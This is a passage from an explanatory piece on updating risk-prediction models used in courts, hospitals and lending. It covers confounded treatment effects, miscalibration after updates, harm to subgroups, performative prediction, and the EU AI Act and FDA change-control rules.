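The prediction is right only if the people who already got reminders were otherwise like the rest. Perhaps they signed up for the texts because they were careful, and only 30% of them would have missed a date without a reminder. A reminder then cuts the risk by a third rather than half, and extending reminders to the others lowers their rate to about 27% and the overall rate to 25%. To avoid this error, the developers need to know why some people received reminders, or the court has to choose the recipients at random for a while.

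They also need a record of who received which action, and examples of each action for every kind of person. Bail data lack these examples for any kind of defendant whom judges always jailed. People's response to an action also has to stay the same when the policy grows. A treatment programme, for example, may work less well once it has ten times as many clients and new staff.

A law that only redefines an outcome is easier to model because developers can apply the new rule to old records. Washington's developers, for example, could delete simple possession from theirs. Editing the records doesn't account for any change in how people or the police behave after the law changes.

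As a precaution, some developers train only on links they expect to last, leaving out inputs whose meaning depends on current practice. Davis, Embí and Matheny say the methods for finding such links are still being developed, and they don't expect any of them to prevent all drift.

### The costs of updating

An update can make scores from different years impossible to compare. After the odds correction in the 1,200-person example, a person who would have scored 60% scores 43% with the same record. A researcher who compared average scores before and after the update would wrongly conclude that people had become safer. Agencies can avoid this by storing the model's version with every score and rescoring old cases with the new version. Rahman and Tabassum point out that lenders may also need risk committees and regulators to approve the cut-offs again.

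Updating can also add errors when nothing has changed. In a simulation with a constant rate of events, *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* found that every updating method made calibration worse than not updating, because each update fitted some of the chance variation in the latest data. One safeguard is to update only if a statistical test favours the new version, as Schnellinger and colleagues did in another part of their study. With quarterly data, only half of the 24 possible updates passed the test. But the test sometimes selected full refits on too little data, and the results were worse than with simple recalibration.

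An update that helps on average may hurt a particular group. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, studied 1,739,666 operations at hospitals for American veterans. They trained models on data from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, and followed two versions of each model until 2023. One version never changed. A monitor triggered two to six recalibrations of the other, depending on the outcome being predicted. The recalibrations changed overall accuracy more than they changed the gaps between Black and white patients or between women and men. They closed a gap that had opened in some periods and widened one in others.

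Recalibrating a model to the overall rate can make its predictions worse for a smaller group. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk for every patient, but the true risk is 8% for men, who make up 90% of patients, and 10% for women. Recalibration lowers every prediction to 8.2%, which is nearly right for men but too low for women, whose predictions were correct before. Checking each group before an update goes live would catch the problem, and estimating a separate correction for women would fix it if the data included enough of them.

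Performative prediction is the most difficult problem, because a retrained model learns from outcomes that the old one influenced. Recording the treatment and modelling it, as above, solves this only if some similar patients went untreated. In the earlier hospital example, where treatment halved a 40% risk for 100 patients, the hospital could withhold it from ten of them at random. It should then expect two more of those ten to suffer the event than if it had treated them. With so few patients, its estimate of the untreated risk would have a standard error of 15 percentage points. Few hospitals would accept that harm for such an imprecise estimate. They could instead keep using data from before the model's introduction, but those data get older every year. They could also rely on patients whom doctors left untreated for their own reasons, but those patients may differ from the rest.

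### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 treats several of the uses described here as high-risk, including credit scoring, tools that help law enforcement assess the risk of reoffending, and many medical devices. Providers of high-risk systems must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime. If a system keeps learning after release, the provider must also limit the risk that biased outputs will feed back into it. After a substantial modification, the provider must reassess whether the system complies with the Act, but changes planned and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them, so later dates may apply, depending on the product.

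American law takes a similar approach to planned changes in medical devices. Since 2022 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to authorize a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application. In its guidance, the FDA asks for a description of each planned change, the method for making and testing it, and an assessment of its risks. For example, a company could plan to recalibrate its model every quarter and state in advance how accurate a new version must be before hospitals receive it. A change outside the plan may need a new application. *Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management* (2026) suggests a broadly similar plan for models of diabetic kidney disease. Under that plan, the first step when performance passes a set limit is to adjust the model's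 intercept and slope, and partial or full retraining follows only if necessary.

These device rules mostly permit updates rather than require them, and they don't apply to the tools that American courts, probation departments and child protection agencies use.
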